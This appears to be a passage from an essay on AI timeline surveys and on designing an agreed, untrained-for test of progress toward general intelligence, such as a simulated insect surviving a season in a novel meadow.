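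Surveys about dates show how far apart the laboratories and other experts are, though not which claim people accept. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked its panel in April and May when general intelligence would exist. The median answer was an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among a group of people with excellent forecasting records. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

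The panel's definition was demanding because it required a machine to be better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. But it did not require a body, so a machine could meet it without being able to do anything a fly can do.

Informed people aren't very firm in their views about when superintelligence will arrive. The person who debated Benson-Tilsen admitted that his median date for it was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after talking to people who expect it soon.

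### What a fair test would need

Both sides would have to agree on the test before running it. The discussion in which Cannell made his remark about honeybees shows why. A reader had proposed training a network to match a cat's vision and predicted, with 80% confidence, that it would fail if the test allowed for the flexibility of real animals. Cannell answered that networks already matched the human visual cortex at recognising images, and that he didn't understand what "flexibility" added. They couldn't agree whether machines had already passed, because nobody had written down what counted as passing.

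The test would also have to be one that nobody had trained for, and keeping the questions secret is not enough if their format is public. An independent group could design a new kind of task after the model's training has ended, or the test could use a real environment that changes by itself, such as a garden.

Most importantly, people who think machine learning is on a path to general intelligence and people who don't would have to expect different results. Some people have committed in advance to revising their views based on METR's time horizons. One person who thought general intelligence was near agreed in an online debate to push the date back significantly if the horizons fell behind trend. Sceptics have made fewer such commitments. They would have to name a result that would change their minds, and then not call it narrow once a machine achieved it.

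A simulated insect could meet all these conditions without needing better batteries. An independent group would build a simulated meadow with changing flowers, weather and predators, and an insect body that no competitor had seen. A finished system would get a short time to learn to use the body, and would then have to survive a season about as often as a bee does, with no help from engineers.

Suppose believers in a path gave such a machine a 60% chance of passing by 2030 and sceptics gave it 10%. Someone who started out 50% confident that there is a path should move to 86% if the machine passed and 31% if it failed. Either result would be stronger evidence than the present lack of a machine insect, because somebody would have been paid to try to build one.

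Byrnes's view would make even this test nearly useless, because there would be no halfway point at which to apply it. He thinks that his new approach will do nothing impressive until it is almost complete, and that at most about 30 person-years of work will then separate the first striking results from machines far better than people at almost everything. A critic replied that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to help the animal that had it, so a partly finished version of the new approach should be able to do something too. Insects give the critic some support, since they learn a good deal without a cortex.
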